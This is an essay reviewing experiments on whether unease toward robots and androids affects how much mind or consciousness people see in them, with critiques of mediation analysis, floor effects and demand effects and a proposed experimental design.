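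The second experiment, with 115 people, added essays on whether baseball is America's national sport. Baker and colleagues now measured dissonance three times, asking first about the past days and weeks, then about the essay, and finally about the robot. Again, the side people argued made no significant difference to their dissonance. Dissonance about the essay (0.24) and about the robot (0.22) predicted how much mind people saw in the robot, but dissonance over the past days and weeks did not (−0.05).

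People rated their reaction to the essay before they saw the robot, so the correlation can't come from their opinion of the robot affecting that reaction. More religious participants also reported more dissonance after the essay, mainly when the topic was God, which suggests that the task did disturb some people. But the indirect path from religiousness through dissonance to perceived mind was not significant (p = 0.09), and the researchers could not assign people to be religious. The direct effect of the essays also reversed. This time, people who argued against a belief saw more mind in the robot, whether they had written about God (3.36 versus 2.97) or baseball (3.35 versus 2.75).

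The way people use rating scales might explain the correlation between dissonance and perceived mind. If some participants tended to choose the middle of every scale, their scores of 4 would be above average for both dissonance about the essay (2.96) and the robot's mind (3.11), so the two ratings would correlate. Their scores for dissonance in daily life would be close to the average of 4.12. This would produce the observed pattern even if dissonance had no effect. Outright carelessness is unlikely, at least in the first experiment, because nearly everyone described the video well. Still, Baker and colleagues' conclusion that dissonance can increase perceived mind is too strong.

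The result is also weak evidence about eeriness. Only one of the six questions mentioned discomfort, and it asked whether people felt uncomfortable answering questions, not whether the robot unsettled them. The other five asked about topics such as doubt and inconsistency. On its own, the discomfort question correlated only weakly with perceived mind (between 0.16 and 0.19), and the link was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second.

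The link is also the reverse of what this view requires, because people who felt more dissonance saw more mind in the robot. If eeriness worked like dissonance, making a robot less unsettling would make it seem less conscious.

Dissonance does not always go with seeing more mind, either. In an earlier experiment that Baker and colleagues describe, people worked with a robot in a simulated hazardous-materials accident, moving among pretend victims and reporting on their condition. Those who felt more dissonance attributed less intention to computers. The robot could not perceive anything around it, and they suggest that its limits disappointed people. Dissonance may make people reconsider what a machine is like, and the machine's behavior may determine whether they then see more or less mind in it.

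### When someone harms a robot

In 2015, someone beheaded hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot built as a social experiment, and left it in a Philadelphia park. Many people expressed sympathy on social media. Two years earlier, Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner had described the "harm-made mind", in which people see more mind in something after someone deliberately harms it. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes their experiments. People who read about deliberate harm to a robot, a patient in a vegetative state or a dead person judged the victim more able to feel pain and saw more mind in it generally.

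The usual explanation for the harm-made mind is the theory of dyadic morality. According to this theory, people think of every moral wrong as involving someone who intends it and someone who suffers from it. When they see a wrongdoer but no obvious victim, they treat whatever the wrongdoer attacked as able to suffer. People may also feel pity, but the theory doesn't require it. The harm-made mind is therefore evidence that feelings affect how much mind people see only if researchers can show that feelings produce it.

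Wieringa and colleagues repeated the robot experiment with 429 people and then with 677. Participants read about George, a complex social robot described either as able to detect and show emotions or as having no emotional abilities. They also read about a Dr. Richardson, who regularly either oiled George's circuits or stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that George could feel pain and that it had each of 18 other mental capacities.

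| Robot | Pain, no harm | Pain, harm | Other capacities, no harm | Other capacities, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with emotional abilities | 2.61 | 2.95 | 3.82 | 3.76 |
| First experiment, without | 1.84 | 2.09 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Second experiment, with emotional abilities | 2.14 | 2.73 | 3.58 | 3.39 |
| Second experiment, without | 1.34 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.17 |

Harm made people a little less certain that George could not feel pain, but on average they still disagreed that it could. Harm accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation in pain ratings, while the description of George's emotional abilities accounted for 8% and 14%. Harm did not have a larger effect on ratings of the emotional robot, although Wieringa and colleagues had expected it to. It also did not change the average rating of the other capacities, unlike in the original research.

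They then used mediation analysis to separate the indirect effect of harm on those other capacities, through perceived pain, from the rest, the direct effect:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

First experiment: −0.05 = −0.18 + 0.13

Second experiment: −0.01 = −0.21 + 0.20

In both experiments, harming the robot had a total effect close to zero on how much mind people saw in it, because two statistically significant effects nearly cancelled out. People saw more pain in a harmed robot and therefore more mind, but apart from that they saw less mind in it. Wieringa and colleagues conclude that people both anthropomorphize and dehumanize a harmed robot.

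The negative direct effect may come from the arithmetic rather than from dehumanization. People who think George can feel pain also tend to credit it with other capacities, so the indirect effect will be positive whenever harm raises the pain ratings. If harm doesn't change the other ratings, the total effect is zero, and the direct effect must be negative to cancel the indirect one. The same results would appear if harm only made people slightly more willing to say that George feels pain.

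Two readers might both give George a 3 for pain, one after reading that Dr. Richardson oils its circuits and the other after reading about the scalpel. If the second reader would have given a 2 without the scalpel story, that reader is probably more skeptical about robots in general and gives lower ratings for the other capacities. Comparing the two makes it look as if the harm reduced how much mind people saw, when it only raised the second reader's pain rating from 2 to 3.

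Wieringa and colleagues offer psychological explanations instead. People may deny that a victim has a mind to excuse the harm, as they do with animals they eat, or they may react automatically at first and then remind themselves that George is only a robot. They may also find an emotional robot uncanny and deny it a mind to feel less uneasy. In that case, unease would lower perceived mind, as this view predicts, but the experiments did not measure unease, so the idea remains untested. Guests at the hotel in Sasebo felt less uneasy after someone told them that robots cannot feel, but that doesn't show that uneasy people reach the same conclusion on their own.

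Wieringa and colleagues asked how morally wrong Dr. Richardson's actions were, but they did not measure pity for George either. Grundke, Stein and Appel (2022), in *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations*, measured something close to pity by asking people how empathic, softhearted and compassionate they felt. They tested whether seeing harm would reduce people's dislike of a robot with advanced mental abilities. Grundke later included these two video experiments in the dissertation *Head and Heart*.

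The robot was Boston Dynamics' Atlas, a mechanical-looking humanoid without a face. Grundke and colleagues presented it either as able to think and feel or as a simple tool. In the first experiment, some people watched it put boxes on a shelf and walk around. Others watched a man with a hockey stick push a box out of its reach several times and then knock the robot over. The second experiment used similar scenes, with a narrator describing the robot's abilities during the video so that people would be less likely to overlook them.

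| Robot | Empathy, no harm | Empathy, harm | Liking, no harm | Liking, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2.35 | 3.45 | 3.70 | 3.84 |
| Second experiment | 2.23 | 2.55 | 3.56 | 3.42 |

In the first experiment, seeing the robot harmed greatly increased empathy but hardly changed liking, both measured on scales from 1 to 5. In the second, empathy rose less and liking did not change significantly. People who felt more empathy liked the robot more. But when Grundke and colleagues controlled for empathy, people liked the harmed robot less than the unharmed one, which fits the dissertation's finding that people dislike apparent incompetence. People can feel much sorrier for a robot without liking it much more, so pity is an unreliable guide even to liking. It is probably a worse guide to eeriness, which the researchers did not measure.

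The experiments also can't show whether pity would reduce an aversion to robots with minds, because participants showed no such aversion. They liked the robot presented as thinking and feeling as much as the one presented as a tool in the first experiment, and more in the second (3.61 against 3.38). Atlas, the robot in the videos, never did anything that looked like thinking or feeling, and Grundke and colleagues suggest that its mechanical appearance made its supposed mind hard to imagine.

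In the second experiment, people felt more empathy for the robot described as having a mind than for the one described as a tool (2.70 against 2.07). Here a belief about the robot's mind changed people's feelings, whereas this view predicts that feelings change how much mind people see. To test that, Grundke and colleagues would have had to ask whether people saw more mind in the robot after watching someone harm it. A separate group of 423 people rated the robot's mind in the second set of videos, using four questions from Gray and Wegner. But Grundke and colleagues used these ratings to check that people had accepted the descriptions, which they had (4.31 out of 7 for the robot with a mind and 2.03 for the tool). Comparing the ratings of the harmed and unharmed robots would have come closer to testing the view.

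### Proposals for designing AI around people's feelings

Some proposals for AI design assume that people's feelings affect how they judge machines. In 2025, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo proposed an "emotional alignment" policy, under which designers would make AI systems that prompt emotional reactions suited to their actual capacities and moral status, so that people don't pity a system that can't feel or stay indifferent to one that can. The same year, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called for companies to avoid building AI that seems conscious, because he fears that people will believe it is and demand rights for it. Schwitzgebel and Sebo's policy relies more on feelings, but it could be worthwhile even if feelings changed only how people treat a machine and not how conscious they think it is. Suleyman's advice doesn't depend on feelings shaping how much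 mind people see, because a chatbot that talks about its own suffering might persuade people directly. But if eeriness does make people less likely to see a mind in a machine, a company could make an unfeeling robot seem conscious just by making it less creepy, without claiming that it can feel.

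## Whether reducing discomfort changes how much mind people see

People may become more comfortable with a robot as they get used to it, without learning anything about its mind. Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2015), in *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, had people meet live robots three times. Their unease fell slightly over the meetings, but on average they did not see more human qualities in the robots.

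### Three meetings with the same robot

The team recruited 60 Japanese students and analyzed data from 58. Each student interacted with one of two robots, both controlled by a hidden operator. One was Geminoid HI-2, an android that copies a real man and can pass for human for several seconds. The other was Robovie R2, which has a head and hands but is plainly a machine. To make the android eerier, the researchers gave it a childlike synthetic voice and jerky movements.

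In the first meeting, the robot asked each student three neutral questions, such as whether it was cold that day. In the next two, it interviewed the student for a made-up job. It was friendly to some students, nodding along and hinting at approval. It was rude to others, shaking its head, making noises of indifference and suggesting they apply elsewhere. The session took about an hour, and the students rated the robot after each meeting, out of its sight.

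Average eeriness, rated from 1 to 5, fell from 3.25 after the first meeting to 3.11 after the third. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the evidence for it is borderline (p = 0.05 for the effect of meetings overall, and 0.08 for the first against the third). Eeriness fell by about the same amount for both robots, so the android remained the eerier one. A timed word-sorting test, meant to detect automatic associations between the robot and eeriness, showed no change. The study had no group that answered the questions repeatedly without meeting the robot again, so some of the fall could come from repeating the questionnaire.

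Złotowski and colleagues measured human qualities with two scales from research on dehumanization. The "human nature" scale covers traits that people think machines lack, such as warmth and basic emotions, and the team treats it as the counterpart of experience. The "human uniqueness" scale covers traits such as intelligence and is closer to agency. Ratings of human uniqueness did not change significantly, but that scale was unreliable.

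Ratings of human nature also fell, from a reported 3.40 after the first meeting to 2.88 after the second and 2.86 after the third, on a scale from 1 to 7. The 3.40 is probably a misprint, because the averages reported for the two robots (3.16 and 2.74) and for the two attitudes (3.21 and 2.67) both imply an overall average of about 2.95, which would make the first rating about 3.1. The small effect size in the paper also fits 3.1 better than 3.40.

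Even this smaller fall seems to come from the rude interviews. The robot showed no attitude until the second meeting, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly before then. If both groups started at about 3.1, their averages for the two interviews follow from their averages for all three meetings:

friendly robot: (3 × 3.21 − 3.1) / 2 ≈ 3.3

rude robot: (3 × 2.67 − 3.1) / 2 ≈ 2.5

Students who met the friendly robot probably saw about as much human nature in it as before, or slightly more. Złotowski and colleagues report no similar difference in how eeriness changed over time. So unease toward the friendly robot seems to have fallen a little while its perceived human nature stayed roughly level. This fits with discomfort having no effect on how much feeling people see, but also with an effect too small for an experiment of this size to detect. And the students rated traits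 such as warmth, not whether the robot was conscious or could feel pain.

People also rated the friendly robot as less eerie than the rude one (3.03 against 3.30). But this lower unease may not be why they gave it higher human nature ratings. The friendly robot nodded and encouraged people, and that warmth could have raised the ratings directly.

The correlations don't suggest that unease lowers those ratings either. Students who found their robot eerier did not see less human nature in it (r = 0.13, not significant). With 58 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.13 and 0.38, so a strong negative link is unlikely. Students who liked their robot more saw more human nature in it (r = 0.54), partly because the scale includes warmth, which overlaps with liking.

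The results also fit poorly with Gray and Wegner's account, because the eerier robot, the android, scored lower on human nature. Złotowski and colleagues suggest that people expected emotional expressions from the android's realistic face, but it stayed stern throughout, while Robovie's fixed face looks a little like a smile.

### Whether people get used to androids

Exposure could reduce unease in several ways, some of which also change what people believe about the robot. Strong reactions tend to weaken with repetition, a process called affective habituation. A familiar face is also easier for the brain to process, which people find mildly pleasant. Neither effect requires learning anything about the robot. But people may also relax because they learn that the robot is harmless, and a conversation can teach them much more about it. An android that keeps the same expression through two job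 interviews, for example, gives people a reason to doubt that it feels anything. If reduced unease made people see more feeling in the android, such doubts could cancel out the increase.

Strait and colleagues doubt that exposure helps, because people's attitudes toward robots did not predict how they reacted to photographs of them. Złotowski and colleagues' experiment is weak, but it is better evidence on this point because it did give people more contact. Grundke and colleagues also did find a link with attitudes. They used the same attitude questionnaire with people who read about a robot, and those with more negative attitudes found the robot eerier (correlations of 0.43 among German speakers and 0.53 among Americans). Attitudes may matter more when people have to imagine the robot.

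Researchers also disagree about what years of contact would do. Barratt (2021) interviewed two of them in *Eroding the uncanny valley*. Burcu Ayşen Ürgen thinks people may begin to move past the valley as they become familiar with robots and their expectations change. Stephanie Lay is less convinced, because people would first need smooth interactions in which they don't fear or doubt the machine.

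Ürgen's own research suggests which expectations might change. Her team recorded people's brain activity while they watched videos of an android, the same machine without its skin, and the person it was modeled on. The android produced a strong response to violated expectations when it moved, but not when it was still. The skinless machine and the person did not produce this response in either case. People could get used to the way androids move without changing their minds about whether androids feel. Someone who has watched dozens of videos of Boston Dynamics' robot dog may no longer be startled when it opens a door, but may still think it has no inner experience.

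An hour is too short to show what happens when people live or work with an android. Złotowski and colleagues call for longer interactions spread over several days. Such a study would have to track who drops out. The people who stay uneasy are probably the most likely to leave, which would make the remaining group seem to have grown more comfortable than it had.

### Changing the face

A designer can reduce unease much faster by giving the robot a different face. In *Robots with Display Screens*, Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues (2013) had a healthcare robot take the blood pressure of 30 people three times each, once with each of three screen displays, in varying order. The screen showed a realistic man's face, the same face in silver with blank holes for eyes, or just the words "healthcare robot".

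People found the realistic face less eerie than the silver one (39.70 against 54.47 out of 100). They also rated the robot with the realistic face highest for experience and the robot with no face lowest. Experience in this study meant feeling pleasure, feeling pain and being conscious. The difference in experience ratings between the realistic and silver faces was not significant (p = 0.072).

We would expect this if comfort made people more willing to believe that a robot is conscious, but the realistic face also had eyes and skin, which could have suggested feeling directly. If unease were responsible, people who found a given face eerier should have seen less experience in it. The correlation was practically zero for the silver face and −0.21 for the realistic one, which is in the right direction but could easily be chance in a group of 30. People who found the realistic face eerier also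 thought the robot less sociable, amiable and trustworthy, and these correlations were stronger (a little over −0.5). People's blood pressure did not differ between the faces, although the researchers had expected the silver one to raise it.

Eyes alone may explain much of the difference in how much mind people see in robots. Dolan (2026), in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind*, describes two experiments by Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster, published in *Consciousness and Cognition*. The researchers used an AI image generator to make 48 realistic pictures of humanoid robots, with and without eyes. In the first experiment, 200 people each rated 24 pictures on questions such as whether the robot could feel fear or act with self-control. They gave robots with eyes higher ratings for both experience and agency, and the difference was larger for robots that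 looked like children.

In the second experiment, 100 people sorted pictures and words as fast as they could. One group's words were about agency, such as "autonomous" and "mindless", and the other's were about experience, such as "emotional" and "unfeeling". People more readily paired words that suggest more mind with robots that had eyes. According to Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025), Hietanen's team takes this as a sign that eyes affect mind perception before people consciously think about it.

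Neither Dolan nor the university mentions any measure of eeriness, and without one the experiments can't show how much unease affected the results. A humanoid without eyes might be unpleasant to look at, and people might see less mind in it partly for that reason. The sorting test has a related weakness. "Mindless" and "unfeeling" are unflattering words, so people may have matched them with eyeless robots because both seemed unpleasant, not because they saw less mind in the robots.

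In *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley*, Schein and Gray showed 110 people a photograph of a middle-aged man, either intact or with his nose or eyes cut out. Without eyes, he seemed more uncanny and less able to feel pain and fear. Cutting out the nose made no significant difference to either rating, so damage to the face can't be the whole explanation. When Schein and Gray accounted for how much the man seemed able to feel, the estimated effect of missing eyes on uncanniness shrank by about a third (the standardized regression coefficient fell from 0.40 to 0.26). They conclude that people were unnerved partly because he seemed unable to feel. But the ratings would also fit the reverse explanation, that people were less willing to credit him with feelings because his face disturbed them.

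Schein and Gray also think that eyes have the opposite effect on robots, making them uncanny by suggesting that they can feel. If so, removing a robot's eyes could make people more comfortable and less inclined to think it conscious. But if an eyeless robot disturbs people the way an eyeless man does, they would become less comfortable instead. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with the 48 robot pictures and asking a separate group to rate how eerie the pictures are.

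### Children's reactions

If people learn to be uneasy about minds in machines, young children should not be uneasy yet. Brink, Gray and Wellman tested this in *Creepiness Creeps In* with 240 children and teenagers aged 3 to 18, most of them recruited at a natural history museum. About half saw a video of the robot Kaspar's face, and the rest saw its wiring from behind, as in Gray and Wegner's experiment with adults. The researchers asked the children whether the robot was nice or creepy, whether it made them feel weird or happy, and how much it could do things like think for itself, feel scared and feel hungry.

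Only children older than nine found the robot Kaspar's face creepier than its wiring. In an article for New Hampshire Public Radio (2017), Brink and Wellman explain that older children, like adults, found a robot creepier the more mind it seemed to have, while younger children preferred a robot they believed could think and make decisions.

Brink and colleagues suggest that children expect machines to have less of a mind as they get older. From about nine to twelve, they also begin to understand that the mind is different from the brain. A robot that seems to have a mind would then start to violate their expectations, as Gray and Wegner's theory requires. However, the study compared children of different ages at one point in time and did not follow the same children as they got older.

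The younger children's answers could also mean that liking a robot makes it seem to have more of a mind. A four-year-old who is delighted by Kaspar may readily agree that it thinks for itself. Brink and colleagues changed neither the children's feelings nor their beliefs, so they can't tell which came first. Their questions also treated "nice" as the opposite of "creepy", so a low creepiness score could reflect affection as well as a lack of unease.

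*Children's Responding to Humanlike Agents Reflects an Uncanny Valley* contradicts the idea that the reaction begins only after age nine. It reports that 80 children aged 5 to 10 reacted to human-like figures much as adults do. Kaspar may be too mild to bother younger children, since even adults were barely uneasy about it. Babies also show signs of a similar reaction at about 12 months, although researchers infer it only from where the babies look. Perhaps children react to odd faces before they learn to worry about machine minds.

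If some of the unease is learned, later generations might not learn it. Brink and Wellman (2017) suggest that children who grow up with humanoid robots may never find them creepy. Their comfort alone wouldn't show whether they think robots are conscious. They might be comfortable because a machine with feelings seems normal to them, or because they have always known robots as household appliances.

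### Differences between adults

In Grundke and colleagues' experiments, the effect of a robot's supposed mind on eeriness also varied among adults, but less than their general unease about robots did. Among German speakers, the supposed mind added 1.96 points of eeriness for people with quite negative attitudes toward robots and 1.07 points for people with fairly positive ones. Among Americans, it added 1.63 and 1.10 points, respectively. So even people with fairly positive attitudes found the robot with a supposed mind clearly eerier.

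Attitudes accounted for about 20% of the variation in eeriness in the first experiment and 28% in the second. The stronger reaction that people with negative attitudes had to a robot with a mind accounted for only another 2% and 0.4%. A publicity campaign that improved attitudes might therefore make people more relaxed about robots in general without much changing how they feel about robots with minds. Religion mattered even less. Stronger belief in a single God went with more unease in the German-speaking sample but not in the American one, and it did not significantly change the effect of the robot's mind in either.

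These experiments tested whether beliefs about a robot's mind cause unease, and in which people. They can't show whether people who are more at ease with robots are more likely to see a mind in them, because the text told participants what the robot could do, and Grundke and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't later say which kind of robot they had read about. If participants had watched a robot and judged its abilities themselves, the researchers could have checked whether those with friendlier attitudes saw more feeling in it. Even then, something other than attitude, such as how much participants knew about robots, might explain the difference.

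### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments changed only people's discomfort and then asked them directly whether a machine was conscious. Broadbent and colleagues asked about consciousness, but they changed the robot's face. Złotowski and colleagues did not change the robot's appearance, but people learned about the robot as they talked to it, and the questions were about human traits. The earlier attempts have other problems. Filtering photographs changes what people see, telling hotel guests that robots cannot feel changes what they believe, and the essays meant to create inner conflict did not create it.

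A better experiment could have some people spend several short sessions in a room with a silent android that does nothing to suggest feeling, while others spend the same time with an ordinary machine. Everyone would then rate how eerie the android is, how much pain or fear it can feel, and whether it is conscious. Alternatively, researchers could use something unrelated to the android, such as a breathing exercise, to calm people before they see it. They would also need to ask about something irrelevant, such as how well the android is built, in case calmer people give higher ratings to everything.

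The experiment would have to be large unless it reduced unease by much more than three short meetings did. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Suppose that lowering eeriness by one standard deviation raises perceived consciousness by 0.3 standard deviations. The meetings in Złotowski and colleagues' study lowered eeriness by about 0.25 standard deviations, so perceived consciousness should rise by 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075. A study would need about 2,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If researchers could lower eeriness by a full standard deviation, they would need only about 180 people in each group.

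## Whether the measurements can show that discomfort changes the judgement

Researchers who can't change discomfort by itself can measure it alongside perceived experience and use mediation analysis to estimate how much of an intervention's effect on one came through its effect on the other. Yam and colleagues concluded from their online experiment that telling people robots cannot feel made Kaspar less eerie partly because people saw less feeling in it. But someone could use the same ratings to argue the reverse, that people felt calmer and therefore saw less feeling in the robot.

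### Running the analysis in both directions

The researchers randomly chose who would read the message, so the message very probably caused the differences between the groups. But the measurements don't show whether the unease or the judgement about the robot's pain came first, because participants reported both after the video ended. The order of the questions doesn't show this either, because someone who felt uneasy first could still answer the question about the robot's pain first.

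Three correlations from the experiment, pooled over the humanoid and mechanical versions of Kaspar, are enough to run the analysis both ways:

p = −0.25 (message and experience)

q = −0.15 (message and eeriness)

r = 0.31 (experience and eeriness)

The first two are negative because people who read the message gave lower ratings. If experience is the middle step, the part of the message's effect on eeriness that passes through it is:

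p × (r − pq) / (1 − p²) = −0.25 × 0.291 ≈ −0.07

The fraction estimates how strongly experience affects eeriness among people who received the same message. If eeriness is the middle step instead, the part of the message's effect on experience that passes through it is:

q × (r − pq) / (1 − q²) = −0.15 × 0.279 ≈ −0.04

The table adds the same calculation for the hotel experiment, where the three correlations were −0.14, −0.11 and 0.35.

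| Experiment and middle step | Total effect of the message | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, through experience | −0.15 on eeriness | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Online, through eeriness | −0.25 on experience | −0.04 | −0.21 |
| Hotel, through experience | −0.11 on eeriness | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Hotel, through eeriness | −0.14 on experience | −0.04 | −0.10 |

Yam and colleagues drew this simple kind of model in their preregistration. Their published analysis, which also compared the two robots, has the same weakness.

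The two versions fit the correlations equally well. Each has three arrows to account for three correlations, so each reproduces them exactly. For example, the correlation between experience and eeriness is 0.291 + (−0.25 × −0.077) = 0.31 with experience in the middle and 0.279 + (−0.15 × −0.208) = 0.31 with eeriness in the middle. The correlations therefore don't favour the version with experience in the middle, even though it explains about half of the online effect on eeriness and the other explains only a sixth of the effect on experience. Statistical significance doesn't distinguish the versions either, because the Sobel test that Gray and Wegner used gives a Z of about 5.4 with experience in the middle and 3.8 with eeriness in the middle, both far above 1.96.

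The wrong model can even have the larger indirect effect. *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class* (Cintron and Thoemmes, 2026) gives an example in which the true model has an indirect effect of 0.04. Reversing one arrow raises the indirect effect to 0.65 without changing the fit. In the online experiment, the indirect effect through experience is larger mainly because the message changed ratings of experience more than ratings of eeriness. We would expect this from a message about feelings, whichever reaction came first.

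Cintron and Thoemmes count 109 causal arrangements that could produce the same three correlations, and randomizing the message rules out 104 of them. Three of the remaining five can be estimated from the data. In these, experience affects eeriness, eeriness affects experience, or something else affects both. In the other two, one affects the other and something else also affects both.

The robot's appearance is one known common cause, because the researchers varied it and the humanoid version scored higher on both experience and eeriness. Controlling for appearance reduces the two indirect effects only slightly, to about −0.06 and −0.04. Other common causes are harder to control for. In Yam and colleagues' survey, for instance, people who tended to see minds in nature and objects gave Kaspar higher ratings on both.

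Rohrer, Hünermund and colleagues explain why an experiment doesn't solve this problem in *That’s a lot to PROCESS! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models*. (PROCESS is the software that Yam and colleagues used for their mediation analysis.) Randomizing the first variable shows its total effect on each of the others, but the second step of an indirect effect, from the middle variable to the outcome, still rests on a correlation. The methods blog Data Colada adds that the analysis can attribute the effects of omitted variables to the middle variable. For example, if the message reduced unease by making people certain that Kaspar was a machine, and that certainty also went with lower experience ratings, the analysis would wrongly attribute some of the certainty's effect on unease to perceived experience.

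*Response to Thoemmes and Lemmer 2019 regarding mediation analysis* defends reversing the arrows as a check for artificial results in experiments, where researchers often measure the middle variable after the outcome. The check can indicate that another order is possible, but it can't show which order is correct here, because the indirect effect is significant in both.

### Why the reversed version doesn't support the fourth view

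People who found Kaspar eerier saw more feeling in it. If eeriness did affect perceived experience in this experiment, the effect was therefore the opposite of what we would expect if discomfort made people see less mind. The model with eeriness as the mediator implies that reducing people's discomfort would make a robot seem less able to feel.

Discomfort could make people more inclined to see a machine as conscious. Someone alone in a house at night may hear a creak, feel nervous and start to suspect that somebody is there. Wieringa and colleagues mention a suggestion from earlier research that people think less about something being "just a robot" when it provokes an emotional response in them. Unease, like pity, might have this effect.

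The positive correlation doesn't rule out the fourth view either. Seeing a robot as able to feel could make people much more uneasy, while that unease made them slightly less willing to believe it can feel. The correlation would still be positive because the first effect is stronger. To separate the two, a researcher would have to estimate four effects (the message on each reaction, and each reaction on the other) from three correlations, which is impossible without further assumptions.

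*The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* goes further and argues that social psychologists should stop relying on this kind of calculation and instead design experiments to learn about the steps between cause and effect. Here, that means changing people's discomfort to test whether it affects their judgement of a machine's consciousness.

### Guessing what the researchers want

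A demand effect could have changed the pain ratings more than the eeriness ratings. The online message said that robots can't feel pain, and participants soon afterwards rated how far they agreed that Kaspar could. To agree, they had to contradict what the researchers had just told them. The message didn't mention eeriness, so participants had less of a hint about how to answer the eeriness questions.

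If some participants gave lower experience ratings just to be consistent with the text, the correlation of −0.25 overstates how much their beliefs changed. The indirect effect through experience would also be misleading, because it would include ratings that didn't reflect a change in belief. The unchanged agency ratings don't rule out this kind of answering, because a careful participant would have noticed that the text was only about feelings.

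Yam and colleagues suggest giving people the message first and the questionnaire later, so that the message is less prominent in their minds when they answer. Asking about eeriness one day and the machine's capacity for experience the next would also prevent the later answer from influencing the earlier one. But Rohrer and colleagues point out that this order doesn't rule out a common cause. For example, wariness of new technology could make someone uneasy about an android on Monday and unwilling to call it conscious on Tuesday, even if the unease didn't cause the unwillingness.

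Demand effects should be less of a problem in an experiment that calms people. Participants who do a breathing exercise and then report how uneasy they feel will probably guess that they are supposed to feel better, but few would guess that the exercise was meant to change their opinion about whether a robot is conscious.

### Ratings near the bottom of the scale

In the online experiment, no group's average rating of experience was above 2.4 on a scale that starts at 1. Ratings this low can't fall much further. This floor effect can make an intervention look weaker than it is.

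The message lowered the humanoid Kaspar's average by about twice as many points as the mechanical robot's, but Kaspar's average started further from the bottom of the scale. Kaspar's average fell 58% of the way to the bottom and the mechanical robot's fell 47%, a much smaller difference. The message may have persuaded people about equally well in both cases.

For the mechanical robot after the message, the standard deviation of perceived experience was 0.93, twice the distance between the average and the bottom of the scale. This usually means most people chose the lowest answers while a few gave much higher ones. Mediation analysis of this kind assumes that each extra point of perceived experience adds the same amount of eeriness, which is doubtful when so many ratings are at one end of the scale.

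If comfort makes robots seem slightly more conscious, the floor of the scale may hide the effect, even though ratings have plenty of room to rise. Someone who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that a robot feels pain will choose 1, and will probably still choose 1 if that rises to one chance in fifty. Making people more uncomfortable would be a worse test, because ratings already at 1 can't fall. A better experiment would make people more comfortable, use a robot that scores nearer the middle of the scale, and ask for a probability from 0 to 100.

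### Rating a robot's feelings and saying that it has a mind

Even a good measure of perceived experience may not capture what people would say if asked directly. *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2024) compared the two kinds of answer using data from six earlier studies with 967 participants. All six used the same humanoid robot, Ray, which a hidden person controlled. Depending on the study, participants watched or met Ray as it took tests of social understanding, played games, did tasks or behaved in morally questionable ways.

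Participants rated Ray from 1 to 7 on 20 abilities. Eight were about feeling, such as being happy. Others were about perceiving and acting, or about social and moral understanding, such as telling right from wrong. Participants also answered yes or no to whether Ray had a mind.

The average rating for feeling was below the midpoint of 4 in every study, ranging from 2.55 to 3.73. Yet about half of the participants said that Ray had a mind. The share ranged from 38% to 56% in five of the studies. The paper's table gives 70% for the remaining study, but its statistical results imply that the "yes" and "no" numbers were accidentally swapped, so the correct share would be 30%.

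Ratings of the robot's capacity to feel best predicted whether people said it had a mind. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point for feeling multiplied the odds of a "yes" by 1.76, enough to raise an even chance to 64%. Each extra point for perceiving and acting multiplied the odds by 1.40, and ratings of social and moral understanding had no clear link with the answer. A researcher who had only the feeling ratings could still easily misjudge how many people thought the robot had a mind.

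The direction of cause is uncertain here too. Koban and Banks say people may notice signs of feeling and then decide the robot has a mind, or may quickly decide it has one and then give higher feeling ratings to justify the decision. They suggest asking people to answer immediately and again after time to think.

Having a mind isn't the same as being conscious either. Participants rated Ray much higher for perceiving and acting (averages of 4.59 to 5.53) than for feeling, and some may have said it had a mind because it seemed to notice things and respond to them. A test of perceived consciousness should therefore ask about consciousness directly, in words people understand.

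The wording of a survey question can matter a great deal. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) describes one study in which most Americans accepted some possibility that AI language models are conscious, and another in which only about 20% of American adults thought that sentient AI already existed. The studies asked about somewhat different things, but someone who sees a small possibility of AI consciousness would count toward the first figure and might not count toward the second. Comșa also distinguishes an explicit belief that a system is conscious from a vague feeling that there is a mind behind it. Discomfort could affect the feeling without changing the belief.

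### An experiment that could decide the question

The best test would randomly divide people into three groups before they all watch the same recording of an android. One group would do something calming, such as a breathing exercise. Another would do a neutral task, such as sorting pictures of furniture. The third, the emotional control group, would watch a funny film chosen to lift their mood without making the android seem less eerie.

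The emotional control is necessary because calm people may also be happier, and happy people may be more generous in their judgements. If the film group found the android just as eerie as the neutral group did but still thought it more conscious, the cause would be mood in general rather than relief from unease. Researchers would need pilot studies to find a suitable film, which shouldn't make people lonely, since loneliness can make people see more mind in things.

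The researchers would then have to check that the calming task reduced unease about the android. The essay task that Baker and colleagues used failed a similar check. Asking about eeriness might affect what people say about consciousness, so only a random half of each group should answer the eeriness questions. The researchers could also check whether everyone has the same factual beliefs about the android, such as whether a person is controlling it.

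Everyone would later take a short survey, presented as being about technology in general. They would rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that the android really feels anything, and say whether they think it is conscious. Half would take the survey the same day and half the next day. A delay makes it harder for participants to guess the study's purpose, but surveying everyone the next day could miss an effect that lasted only an hour.

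The main analysis would compare the groups' average answers, with no need for mediation analysis. To estimate how much unease itself matters, researchers could divide one difference between the calmed and neutral groups by another:

effect of one point of eeriness = difference in perceived consciousness / difference in eeriness

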